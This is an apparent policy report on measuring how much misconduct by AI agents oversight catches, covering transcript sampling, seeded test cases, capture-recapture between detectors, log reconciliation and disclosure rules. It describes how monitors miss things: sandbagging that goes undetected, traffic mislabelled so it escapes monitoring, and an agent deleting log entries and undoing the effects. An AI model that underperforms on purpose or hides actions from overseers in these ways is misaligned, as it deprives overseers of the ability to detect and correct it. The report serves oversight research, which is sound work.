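Suppose that 10,000 of the company's million transcripts come from agents that can change systems its customers rely on. A random sample of 300 will include about three of them. If all three are clean, the 95% bound for that group is 63%, so the result says almost nothing about the most dangerous agents. (The rule of three doesn't work for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the exact formula.) Staff could instead read 200 transcripts from the dangerous group and 100 from the rest:

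| Group | Bound with 300 chosen from all transcripts | Bound with 200 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 high-access transcripts | 63%, or about 6,300 | 1.5%, or 150 |
| 990,000 other transcripts | About 1%, or 10,000 | 3%, or about 30,000 |

Staff read the same number of transcripts but learn far more about the high-access agents, while the bound for the others becomes weaker. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad action by a high-access agent would be. Each result applies only to its own group, so a company can't read 200 high-access transcripts and quote 1.5% as the bound for all its agents.

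In value-weighted selection, larger items are more likely to be sampled. Auditors often do this by sampling individual units of money and examining the invoice or balance that contains each one. A company could likewise draw random tokens and read the runs they came from. In the earlier example of 99 runs of 10,000 tokens and one run of 10 million, a randomly chosen run has a 1% chance of being the long one, while a randomly chosen token has a 91% chance of coming from it.

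The number of tokens isn't always a good measure of danger, because an agent needs very few to delete a database. A run with an incomplete log also looks smaller than it was, so it is less likely to be sampled. The company could weight runs by the agent's access instead, but it would have to judge correctly which kinds of access are dangerous. OpenAI misjudged a similar question before the attack on Hugging Face. If a company keeps at least a small random sample of every group, it has some chance of discovering that it ranked the groups wrongly.

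### Do trained people trust small samples too much?

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, asked people at two psychology meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had just produced a statistically significant result. They then asked how likely it was that a further ten subjects would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%, but a reasonable estimate was about 48%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

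"Belief in the Law of Small Numbers" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971) argued that people expect even a small random sample to closely resemble its population. Someone with this belief would expect a random sample of 300 transcripts from a million to include a bad one if there were thousands to find. But if 5,000 of the million were bad, the sample would still contain none 22% of the time.

Experience may not correct the belief. In another question, a student had repeated an experiment on 20 animals and found a weaker effect than before. The most common recommendation was to look for an explanation of the difference, although chance could easily have produced it. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people who find explanations for chance variation never learn how large it is. They recommended that researchers calculate the uncertainty instead of relying on intuition.

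These were small groups of volunteers answering questions about significance tests, so the size of their error doesn't carry over to people reading transcripts. People can also distrust a sample for the wrong reason. *The role of sample size in sample evaluation* describes experiments in which people did trust larger samples more, but seemed to judge size as a share of the population. Such a person might prefer 50 transcripts out of 500 to 300 out of a million, because 10% is a larger share than 0.03%. If both samples are clean, the first still allows a bad share of up to about 5.5%, and the second only 1%. A manager who judges samples this way would trust the small team's sample too much and the company's too little.

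Auditors' samples are often small. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts at six large firms. The firms' policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items for testing a control when the auditor expected no failures. These sizes come from the same formula as the rule of three. A clean sample of 22 gives 90% confidence that the control fails less than 10% of the time, and a clean sample of 59 gives 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. Auditors who know these limits and have other evidence aren't overtrusting the sample.

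One of the experts reported that audit teams sometimes misunderstood their samples, dismissing an error because it was small without considering what it implied for all the items they hadn't examined. Five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection when testing controls, and only one of those five reported requiring a larger sample to make up for it.

In *Audit sampling research*, Elder, Akresh and colleagues (2013) reviewed earlier studies and found signs that auditors may underestimate risk, and the assurance they need, so they can do less testing. If so, some samples are small partly because auditors want to save work, and not only because they have poor intuition about chance. A company that has to pay people to read transcripts has a similar incentive. But Elder and colleagues cautioned that some of this research predated newer standards and regulation.

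Later evidence is more favourable to auditors. Durney, Elder and Glover, in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, found that auditors used larger samples and handled errors better after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that tightened the rules for auditors, and that the accounts contained fewer errors. They concluded that earlier criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious concern in most cases. The auditors had detailed standards and a regulator that inspected their work, so their improvement doesn't suggest that people reading agents' transcripts would do as well without either.

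## How can an overseer estimate what it missed?

A random sample with no bad transcripts sets an upper limit on how many there could be overall. It doesn't show how well a company catches them, because the sample contained none for reviewers to catch. To estimate what it misses, the company can plant bad cases, compare what two detectors catch, or check its lists against records that another system keeps.

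### Planting cases and seeing how many come back

Estimating misses from seeded cases takes four steps:

1. Staff write transcripts of the misconduct that worries the company.
2. They mix these with real transcripts, keep a private list of them and don't tell the reviewers.
3. They count how many the company catches.
4. They divide the number of real incidents caught in the same period by the share of seeded cases caught.

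If the company catches 40 of 50 seeded cases, its recall is 80%. If it also caught 12 real incidents, the estimated total is:

12 / 0.80 = 15

So the company missed about three incidents. With only fifty test cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 67% to 89%, which puts the total number of incidents between 13 and 18. The true uncertainty is somewhat wider because chance also affects how many of the real incidents the company caught.

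This assumes that the company catches real incidents as readily as seeded ones. If it catches 80% of the seeded incidents but only 20% of the real ones, its 12 catches imply 60 real incidents, of which it missed 48.

The seeded cases must also pass through every step that the real incidents passed through. Most flagged transcripts may never be read by a person. At Anthropic, people see only about one in 2,000, according to figures from Pistillo and colleagues. Suppose the monitor flags 40 of the 50 seeded cases, later filters keep ten of those, and the people who read the ten recognise eight. If people also had to confirm the 12 real incidents, the overall detection rate is 8 / 50, or 16%, and the estimate is 12 / 0.16, or 75 incidents. Dividing by the monitor's 80% detection rate instead would give an estimate of 15, which is 60 fewer.

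### Planted bugs in software

In 1970 Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly adding errors to a program to counter programmers' overconfidence. He borrowed the idea from air-defence radar, where artificial targets kept operators alert and showed how many they were catching. Harlan Mills proposed using planted errors to estimate how many real ones remained. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling", but still treats an estimate with known weaknesses as better than a guess.

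Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, show how badly the assumptions can fail. They used more than 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. Their test programs included 16 from a bug-finding competition, with a total of 978 injected bugs. The fuzzers found 828 (85%) of the injected bugs but none of the 50 known real bugs in the same programs.

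Someone who applied the seeding formula here would divide the zero real bugs found by 0.85 and conclude that the programs had none. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the injected bugs were easier to find because they lay close to the code a program runs most often. The AI equivalent might be a seeded case in which the agent misbehaves in a project's main file, when a real agent would do it in a script that nobody opens.

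The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Andrews (2005) found that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while small automatic changes to the code, called mutants, behaved much like real bugs. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024) drew on experiments with 357 real faults in five programs, in which test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults.

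Just's result supports using seeded cases to choose the better of two monitors. Going from 12 incidents to 15 also requires a monitor to catch about the same share of real incidents as of seeded cases. Two monitors could catch 90% and 70% of seeded cases but only 30% and 10% of real incidents. The seeded cases would then rank the monitors correctly, but estimates based on them would greatly understate what each one missed.

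### Two tests of airport security with opposite results

At many airports, the X-ray software projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. Under European rules, officers who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

At one European airport, officers caught 88% of these false threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers there to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for having oversampled images that officers had missed, the researchers found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Images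 looked unrealistic 65% of the time when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats officers would catch. A simple calculation limits how much of the 88% could come from the odd-looking images. Suppose officers caught every one of them. They must then have caught this share of the rest:

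(88% − 34%) / 66% ≈ 82%

So the miss rate on realistic images would be at most 18%, compared with 12% overall. This modest correction covers only flaws that officers could see. A real bomb may differ from the stored images in ways the officers lacked the experience to notice, because they hardly ever see real bombs.

The false threats also change the behaviour they are used to measure. They make targets less rare, which makes them easier to find, and officers learn at once when they have missed one. Both effects are useful while the seeding continues. But if a company seeded its transcripts for one month and then stopped, its reviewers' recall might fall while the company kept quoting the higher figure.

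Undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that the investigators succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials briefed on the results. One investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who then searched him by hand missed the fake bomb taped to his back. When the department repeated the tests in 2017, the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to an ABC News source cited by Fortune (2017).

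The public can't check these figures. The department inspector general's one-page public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015), omits the number of tests and their results because they are classified or restricted. It states that the tests examined the body scanners, the software that marks suspicious areas on a passenger's outline, and the officers. Roth (2015), the inspector general, told the Senate that covert tests had exposed failures by both people and machines.

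Officers caught 88% of the threats in one test and 4% in the other. The tests took place on different continents, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of realism. But the X-ray software tests only whether an officer notices a threat, because it puts the threat directly on the officer's screen. An undercover investigator also tests the scanner, its software and the search by hand, and a failure at any point lets the weapon through.

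The investigators may also have been unusually hard to catch. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the agency that runs the checkpoints, called such testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Officers might therefore catch an ordinary smuggler far more often than 4% of the time. An AI developer could make the same excuse for a bad result, but it would be weaker, because an agent that works inside the company may be able to read about the monitoring or even edit its code.

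Seeded cases for AI monitors have the same weakness. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, tested a monitor OpenAI formerly used and found that its measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test cases. A developer who ran only the easiest tests could sincerely report that the monitor missed almost nothing. GovAI considers results from synthetic attacks informative only if the attacks resemble real ones, which is hard to establish for misconduct nobody has seen yet.

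### Comparing two detectors

If nobody knows what real misconduct looks like, an estimate that uses only real incidents would help. Biologists make a similar kind of estimate when they count the fish in a lake, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

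For AI incidents, let *N* be the unknown total. One detector finds *n₁* incidents, another finds *n₂*, and both find *m* of the same ones. The second detector has therefore found *m* of the first one's *n₁*. If it is equally likely to find an incident whether or not the first detector did, it should have found the same share of the total:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N

Rearranging gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, treats comparing two detectors' finds and fault seeding as variants of a single method. In seeding, the planted errors take the place of the first detector's finds. The report gives an example with 100 bugs, in which one programmer finds 20 and another, working separately, finds 25. If both find the same five bugs, the formula gives the correct total of 100. If they happen to share six, the estimate falls to 83, and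 if they share four, it rises to 125. A company with only a few shared incidents should expect errors of this size even when every assumption holds.

A larger error arises when some incidents are easier to find than others. Both detectors then tend to find the easy ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. According to the Air Force report, the second programmer can in practice find only the easier bugs, so the formula estimates the number of easier bugs.

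Detectors with opposite strengths make the estimate too high. Suppose there are 100 cases of sabotaged code and 100 misleading summaries. A monitor catches 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, while employees do the reverse, so each finds 100 incidents. If their detections are independent within each group, both find the same nine incidents in each, or 18 in all. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 18, or about 556, but there are only 200 incidents. A company that acted on this estimate would waste time searching for hundreds of incidents that never happened, though that is less dangerous than believing it had found everything.

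### What does OpenAI's comparison with employees show?

OpenAI's statement that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported is a capture-recapture result, though OpenAI doesn't present it as one. The employees are the second detector, and the monitor also flagged every incident they found, so *m* equals *n₂*. The formula then gives *N* = *n₁*, which means the monitor missed nothing.

Here is how that could happen to a monitor that misses most incidents, using invented numbers:

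| | Obvious incidents | Subtle incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually happened | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Monitor flags | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Employees report | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both find | 20 | 0 | 20 |

N = 600 × 20 / 20 = 600

The estimate is 600 incidents, but the true number is 1,800. The monitor's recall is 33%, but the comparison makes it look like 100%. The monitor and the employees both miss the 1,200 subtle incidents, so no formula that uses only their two lists can recover them. The Air Force report also describes making a separate estimate for each level of difficulty, but this wouldn't help because neither list contains any subtle incidents. The company would have nothing to put in the formula for that category and might not know it existed.

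Even without a shared blind spot, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees reported 20 incidents, a monitor that catches only 86% of such incidents would still catch all of them about 5% of the time.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure false negatives, the bad actions that a monitor fails to flag, on real traffic, so it isn't claiming perfect recall. Comparing what the monitor flags with what employees noticed in passing is still a useful minimum test, since a monitor that missed those things would clearly be poor.

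People reading randomly chosen transcripts would be a better second detector, because they could come across incidents that aren't conspicuous. But they would come across very few. If the 1,800 incidents were in 1,800 different transcripts out of ten million, a random sample of 5,000 transcripts would contain about one incident.

### Do AI detectors miss the same things?

A company could instead use two different monitors, which costs much less than paying people to read transcripts. One of OpenAI's monitoring researchers has said that OpenAI runs several monitors over each transcript, including older models. But monitors from one developer may have learned from similar data and so make similar mistakes.

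Two programs that detect AI-written text can miss many of the same texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the newer of two detectors from the same developer missed only 4% of the AI-written texts that the older one had caught, but 36% of those that the older one had missed. The researchers therefore did not count the two as independent evidence.

To see what such an overlap does to capture-recapture, take 1,000 AI-written texts and suppose that the older detector catches 800 (an invented figure). The newer one catches 96% of those, which is 768, and 64% of the other 200, which is 128. That makes 896 in all:

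N = 800 × 896 / 768 ≈ 933

The two detectors together found 928 of the 1,000 texts and missed 72. The formula estimates a total of 933, which implies that they missed about five. The estimated total is about 7% too low, but the estimated number of missed texts, which is what the overseer wants to know, is too low by a factor of about 14.

### Counting the actions that no log recorded

Capture-recapture works better when the two records fail for different reasons. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested it on actions missing from an agent's logs. This problem arises before review, where someone may read a bad action and not recognize it as bad.

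Besides the logs, Theodoro used the final state of the agents' environment. If an agent deletes a customer's record, the record is gone whether or not the deletion was logged. The final state doesn't show actions that the agent later undid or overwrote, but these gaps have a different cause from gaps in the logs, which can occur when a logging service crashes.

Suppose the logs contain 300 actions, the final state shows traces of 200, and 180 appear in both. The formula gives 300 × 200 / 180, or about 333. The two sources together contain 320 different actions, so about 13 are in neither.

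For the main test, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and shut down the services that relayed the logs for 15 to 45 seconds in each run. An independent ledger kept the true count, which was between 316 and 353 actions. On average, 6.8% of the actions were in neither the logs nor the final state. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly, it seems, because the laptop running the test had gone to sleep or was low on battery. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

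Theodoro then left out the final state and compared two sets of logs with each other. The interval now contained the true number in only ten of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The shutdowns had stopped both sets of logs at once, so the actions missing from one were often missing from the other, and the two sets agreed well.

The estimate also failed without warning in simulations where the logs and the final state tended to miss the same actions. When Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from about 95% to 19%, yet the intervals were barely wider. In a separate experiment, an agent had a tool that ran many actions from one script, which the logs recorded as a single call, and the method's success rate fell to 76%. Theodoro concludes that an overseer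 has to judge from the system's design whether the method will work, because the result looks much the same when it doesn't.

This is one test on one machine, with short replayed sessions and no agent trying to hide its actions. An agent that wanted to conceal an action might remove it from the log and undo its visible effects, creating the kind of related gap that misled the estimate.

### Checking the inventory against someone else's records

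Capture-recapture uses two incomplete records to estimate what both missed. Sometimes a company doesn't need to estimate this, because another system has already recorded the activity for other reasons. Model providers count tokens for billing. Security systems track the credentials (digital keys) they issue, which agents need to open databases and other software. Computing clusters record who used which machines, and network equipment records which outside services a computer contacted.

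To test its inventory, a company would take one of these records for a fixed period, match each entry to an agent on the list, and investigate whatever is left over. Suppose the inventory lists 400 agents, the security system shows 460 keys that agents used last month, and 380 of the keys belong to listed agents. If each agent has one key, the inventory contains:

380 / 460 ≈ 83%

of the agents that used a key. It lacks 80 agents, and the company now has their keys and can find their owners. Neither of the other methods provides this. A recall of 80% on seeded cases suggests that real incidents have escaped but doesn't say where they are.

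The 20 listed agents without keys may be idle or retired, or they may work in a way the security system can't detect. If they are active, there could be more agents like them that are on neither list. Applying capture-recapture to the two lists gives 400 × 460 / 380, or about 484 agents, which is four more than the 480 that appear on at least one list. Four is probably too low an estimate of the missing agents, because an engineer who never registered an agent may also have given it a personal key.

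A company can also check its logs against its provider's bill. If the provider charged for 50 billion tokens and the logs contain 46 billion, about 8% of the tokens went unrecorded. The company can also compare the bill with the number of tokens its monitors read. That would expose monitors that skip subagents, as Anthropic's did, because the provider charges for subagents' tokens too.

The main weakness of an independent count is that activity can bypass the point where the counting happens. An employee who pays for an agent with a personal card doesn't appear on the company's bill. An agent running a downloaded model on a laptop creates no bill, and may contact no outside service. Theodoro's simulations included a counter that numbered each action as it passed through a gateway, so that a missing number revealed a missing record. When logs lost records one at a time, the counter was accurate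 and gave a narrower interval than capture-recapture. But when 5% of the actions bypassed the gateway, the counter's interval almost never contained the true number, while the capture-recapture interval still did in 93% of trials.

A more ordinary problem is choosing what to count. Thirty agents may share one API key, and one agent may use several, so a company that counts keys as agents could conclude that its inventory is complete when dozens of agents are missing. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but if 8% of tokens are unaccounted for, they could come from thousands of harmless requests or from one agent that worked unseen for a week.

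The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did this kind of check using the agents' message board. OpenAI's logging system hadn't created the board, so it could reveal missing transcripts. Such work is slow when nobody has prepared for it. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigation, which also had to deal with 1.2 million message board entries, took six days on site instead of the planned two.

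### Which method tests which stage?

None of these methods tests all five stages of detection equally well:

| Stage | Seeded cases | Two detectors | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the inventory | Only if testers secretly launch an unlisted agent | Yes, with two lists that different people compile | Yes |
| Activity recorded | Only if testers run a real agent | Yes, with records that fail for different reasons | Yes |
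| Record reviewed | Yes, if testers add the case before any sampling or filtering | Poorly, because neither detector finds what neither reads | Yes, by comparing the runs that took place with the runs that monitors read |
| Bad action flagged | Yes, for misconduct like the seeded cases | Yes, unless the detectors share blind spots | No |
| Flag judged correctly | Yes, if the case goes all the way to a person | Only if two people judge the same flags separately | No |

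The way testers plant a case largely determines what they learn from it. If they insert a finished transcript into the monitor's queue, the monitor is sure to receive it, just as the airport X-ray software puts the threat on the screener's screen. They could instead copy the undercover investigators by having an engineer start an unregistered agent, let it do something forbidden but harmless, and wait to see whether anyone notices. This tests every stage at once, but each attempt takes much longer to arrange, so the company will have fewer results and a wider interval. A hundred inserted transcripts and five unregistered agents would probably teach it more than either method alone.

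A company can also measure different stages with different methods and multiply the results. In the imaginary company whose agents committed 1,000 bad actions a year, the inventory and the logs together preserved 85.5% of them. Later steps caught 50.4% of what remained. Independent counts could measure the first share, and seeded transcripts added to the logs could measure the second:

0.855 × 0.504 ≈ 43%

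This matches the true end-to-end detection rate only because the example assumes that bad actions are as common among unlisted and unlogged agents as elsewhere. A bill or a list of keys can't show whether that assumption is true, so the company would have to track down some of the 80 unlisted agents and review what they did.

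## What should overseers report, and who should check it?

A company that measures how much misconduct it catches doesn't have to tell anyone the result. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about how they monitor their internal agents' finished runs, and neither has published enough for outsiders to work out how well its monitoring performs overall. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its synthetic attacks reach a person, and OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports may cover only obvious misbehaviour.

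### Five recommendations

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, separately for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of seeded cases that the monitoring process sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those cases that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the seeded cases similar to the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

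Overseers should break down the first figure because OpenAI could monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic while the tests behind the Hugging Face attack went unread.

The second and third figures show where a company loses cases. Suppose it plants 100 cases, 42 reach human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 36. The monitors and filters have lost 58 and the reviewers only six, so retraining the reviewers would achieve little. Hardly anyone has measured how many cases human reviewers miss. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research report that their organisation has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no published test of the human reviewers who follow the monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work.

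Review delays vary widely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a developer where people see a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. Anthropic has said its reviews almost always happen within a week, which is a long time for an agent that works around the clock. Pistillo and colleagues would also count the time until someone has fixed the problem. They point out that a surge of flags could overwhelm a small team. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear, though staff would surely read faster in an emergency.

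The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow. Griffin and colleagues define the quantity a developer wants to know as the chance that a monitor will miss an agent's first dangerous action after deployment. Before deployment, nobody has a real example of that action to copy, so a company can't prove that its seeded cases are realistic. But it can explain how it made them and give a separate result for each method. That would help readers, because the miss rate Griffin and colleagues measured depended heavily on the method.

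Pistillo and colleagues instead propose a single figure, the share of flaws planted across all agent activity that neither monitors nor people catch. They cite the precedent of American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside their patients' samples or face sanctions. A single miss rate is harder to misread than a series of percentages, but it doesn't show the company what to fix. It also probably makes the company's oversight look better than it is, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

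### A one-page coverage statement

Here is how an imaginary company might report on agents that write code, answer customers and take security tests. All the figures are invented, and the dates are in 2026.

| Measure | Denominator | Result | 95% interval | Date | Known exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the inventory | 460 keys that agents used | 83% | Full count | October | Agents without keys or on personal accounts |
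| Tokens recorded | 50 billion billed | 92% | Full count | October | Models running on staff laptops |
| Coding tokens monitored | 35 billion billed | 98% | Full count | October | Reasoning that one supplier hides |
| Customer-service tokens monitored | 10 billion billed | 70% | Full count | October | Clients whose contracts forbid review |
| Security-test tokens monitored | 5 billion billed | 10% | Full count | October | Tests that contractors run |
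| Seeded cases that reach a person | 100 planted in the logs | 42% | 33–52% | 5–16 October | Misconduct spread over several runs |
| Those cases that reviewers escalate | 42 | 86% | 72–93% | 5–16 October | Night and weekend reviews |
| Median time to escalation | 36 escalated cases | 5 hours | 3–9 hours | 5–16 October | The 64 cases that nobody escalated |
| Bad transcripts among those not flagged | 300 chosen at random from 1 million | 0% | 0–1% | 2–6 November | Faults that readers can't recognise |

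Overseers should include a short note on who wrote the seeded cases, what misconduct the cases contained and where they entered the process. Here, staff from outside the monitoring team added finished transcripts to the logs before any sampling or filtering.

The company could have written "we have strong visibility into our agents" instead. Its director might believe this, with the 98% in mind, and nobody could prove it false because it has no denominator. A board member who reads the table can see that the company leaves 90% of its security-test activity unread and that people escalate only 36 of 100 planted cases.

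The table also allows a rough estimate for all the activity on the company's bill. If bad actions are as common in unrecorded activity as elsewhere, the company catches:

0.92 × 0.36 ≈ 33%

Multiplying by the 83% in the first row as well would count the same losses twice, because the bill already includes unlisted agents that use the company's account. So would multiplying by the monitored shares, because the seeded cases were already subject to any sampling.

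The intervals help the company avoid reading too much into a small improvement. If it caught 42 of 100 cases in its next test instead of 36, chance could easily explain the difference. The exclusions are less dependable because the company can list only the ones it knows about.

GovAI's recommendations correspond to the rows on monitoring, seeded cases and time. The first two rows and the last go beyond them. Without those three rows, a company could follow all five recommendations and still not reveal that one-sixth of its agents are missing from its list.

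### Why an old figure can mislead

A detection rate can become inaccurate a few months after a company measures it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, identifies more than twenty ways oversight might deteriorate. For example, much of today's monitoring depends on models reasoning in text that people can read, but future models might reason in internal states that nobody can read.

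UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* judges that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on. The paper relies mostly on expert judgment about the future, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning and whether monitoring actions alone would then be enough.

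According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra can already do more without writing out its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6, and has better control over the reasoning it does write. When prompted, it can also deliberately underperform in tests without alerting monitors built to catch this. A company that measured its monitor on GPT-5.6 and then moved its agents to Astra would need to measure it again. The company could also report the monitor's recall with and without access to the agent's reasoning, to show how much recall it could lose if that reasoning stopped being useful.

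### When companies report on themselves

Companies have the logs, staff and computing power to produce these figures faster and more cheaply than anyone else. But Pistillo and colleagues observe that companies disclose information voluntarily, sporadically and in metrics they choose themselves. Publishing honest figures can also put a company at a disadvantage. If two rivals each catch a third of bad actions, and one publishes that figure while the other advertises strong visibility, the first may well lose customers to the second.

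Charnock and colleagues see the same difficulty with voluntary outside assessments, which can expose a well-intentioned company to legal and reputational risks while a company that refuses them avoids those risks. They mention an American court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company may also earn trust by publishing and fixing its weaknesses, but it has to bear the embarrassment first.

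### Outside assessors and their terms

An outsider may find gaps that don't show up in a company's own figures. When a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, he found that changing a single setting made the system treat an agent's traffic as if it didn't come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The system was then much less likely to monitor that traffic. Charnock and colleagues relay METR's view that this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If a company used the same labels to calculate its coverage, it would leave the mislabelled traffic out of the total, and the percentage monitored would still look excellent.

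How much the public learns depends on the terms. METR describes those of its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Charnock and colleagues suggest stricter terms for future assessments:

| Question | METR's pilot | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company withdraw? | Yes, silently, until it approves the release of its non-public information | An agreement could let it block the findings, but the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates |
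| What can it redact? | Any non-public information about itself | Sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Do readers learn of redactions? | Only if METR considers them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | Yes, the assessor says whether any redaction is material |
| Can it veto the public report? | No, but it receives a draft a week before publication | No, the assessor keeps editorial control |
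| How often does it happen? | One month-long window, with a tentative plan to repeat it | Continuously, with a detailed report at least every quarter |

Companies that silently withdraw from an assessment can distort its overall results even if every published finding is true. Suppose ten companies join, and five catch 80% of bad actions while the other five catch 30%. The average is 55%. If three of the weaker companies leave unannounced, the average among the rest rises to 66%, and readers have no way to correct for it. If the assessor had named the three, readers could at least have guessed why they left.

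METR says that its need for good relations with companies influenced which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. METR had reasons to be lenient, since companies had never given it so much non-public information with so much editorial freedom, and some might have refused to take part on stricter terms. Companies also give METR access to models and free tokens, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. Charnock and colleagues say assessors should avoid both significant commercial ties to the companies they assess and any payment that depends on the findings.

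Redaction was still a problem later in the year, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the published version. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was also dropped midway through the assessment.

Outside investigators can also lack the access they need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks they need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. Charnock and colleagues report that in the investigation that followed, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

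A company that decides when to invite assessors may choose a time when it expects good results, and one that knows the date can tidy up first. Food inspectors avoid this by arriving unannounced, and the American nuclear regulator permanently stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to hosting assessors continuously, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised them access similar to an employee's. But few organisations are qualified to do this work, so constantly assessing several companies would strain them.

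### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. Under the text as amended in July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets human overseers stay aware of their own possible automation bias, understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it. For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

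These duties don't apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The AI Act's duty on automation bias concerns awareness, but in the simulated flights, warnings and training did little to help people notice what the computer failed to announce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. Its point about context is a good one, because competing tasks made people complacent in the flight simulator, and an AI provider has little control over how busy its customers' staff are.

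Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch or what share of a system's activity they review. It also covers only high-risk systems, so it would probably not apply to an agent that edits its developer's own code.

Other laws come closer to the problem of internal agents. Charnock and colleagues describe three sets of rules:

- California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.
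- Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, which includes publishing a safety framework.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

None of these provisions requires a coverage figure. Pistillo and colleagues, who also looked at several bills before the US Congress, conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require specific information about how companies delegate work and review to AI. They want CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, to write a common reporting standard that such laws could use.

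A legal minimum for coverage would be a poor substitute. The imaginary company monitors 84% of its billed tokens. If a law required 90%, the company could classify its security tests as research exempt from the rule and raise its coverage to 92% without monitoring any more tokens. Requiring companies to publish the denominator and the exclusions would make this easier to spot, and an annual audit like the one in Illinois could check both.

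### Could publishing the gaps help a misbehaving model?

Agents can search the web, and developers may train future models on what companies publish. An agent that reads the imaginary company's statement learns that monitors rarely read security tests, and it or a human attacker could use that information to avoid the monitors.

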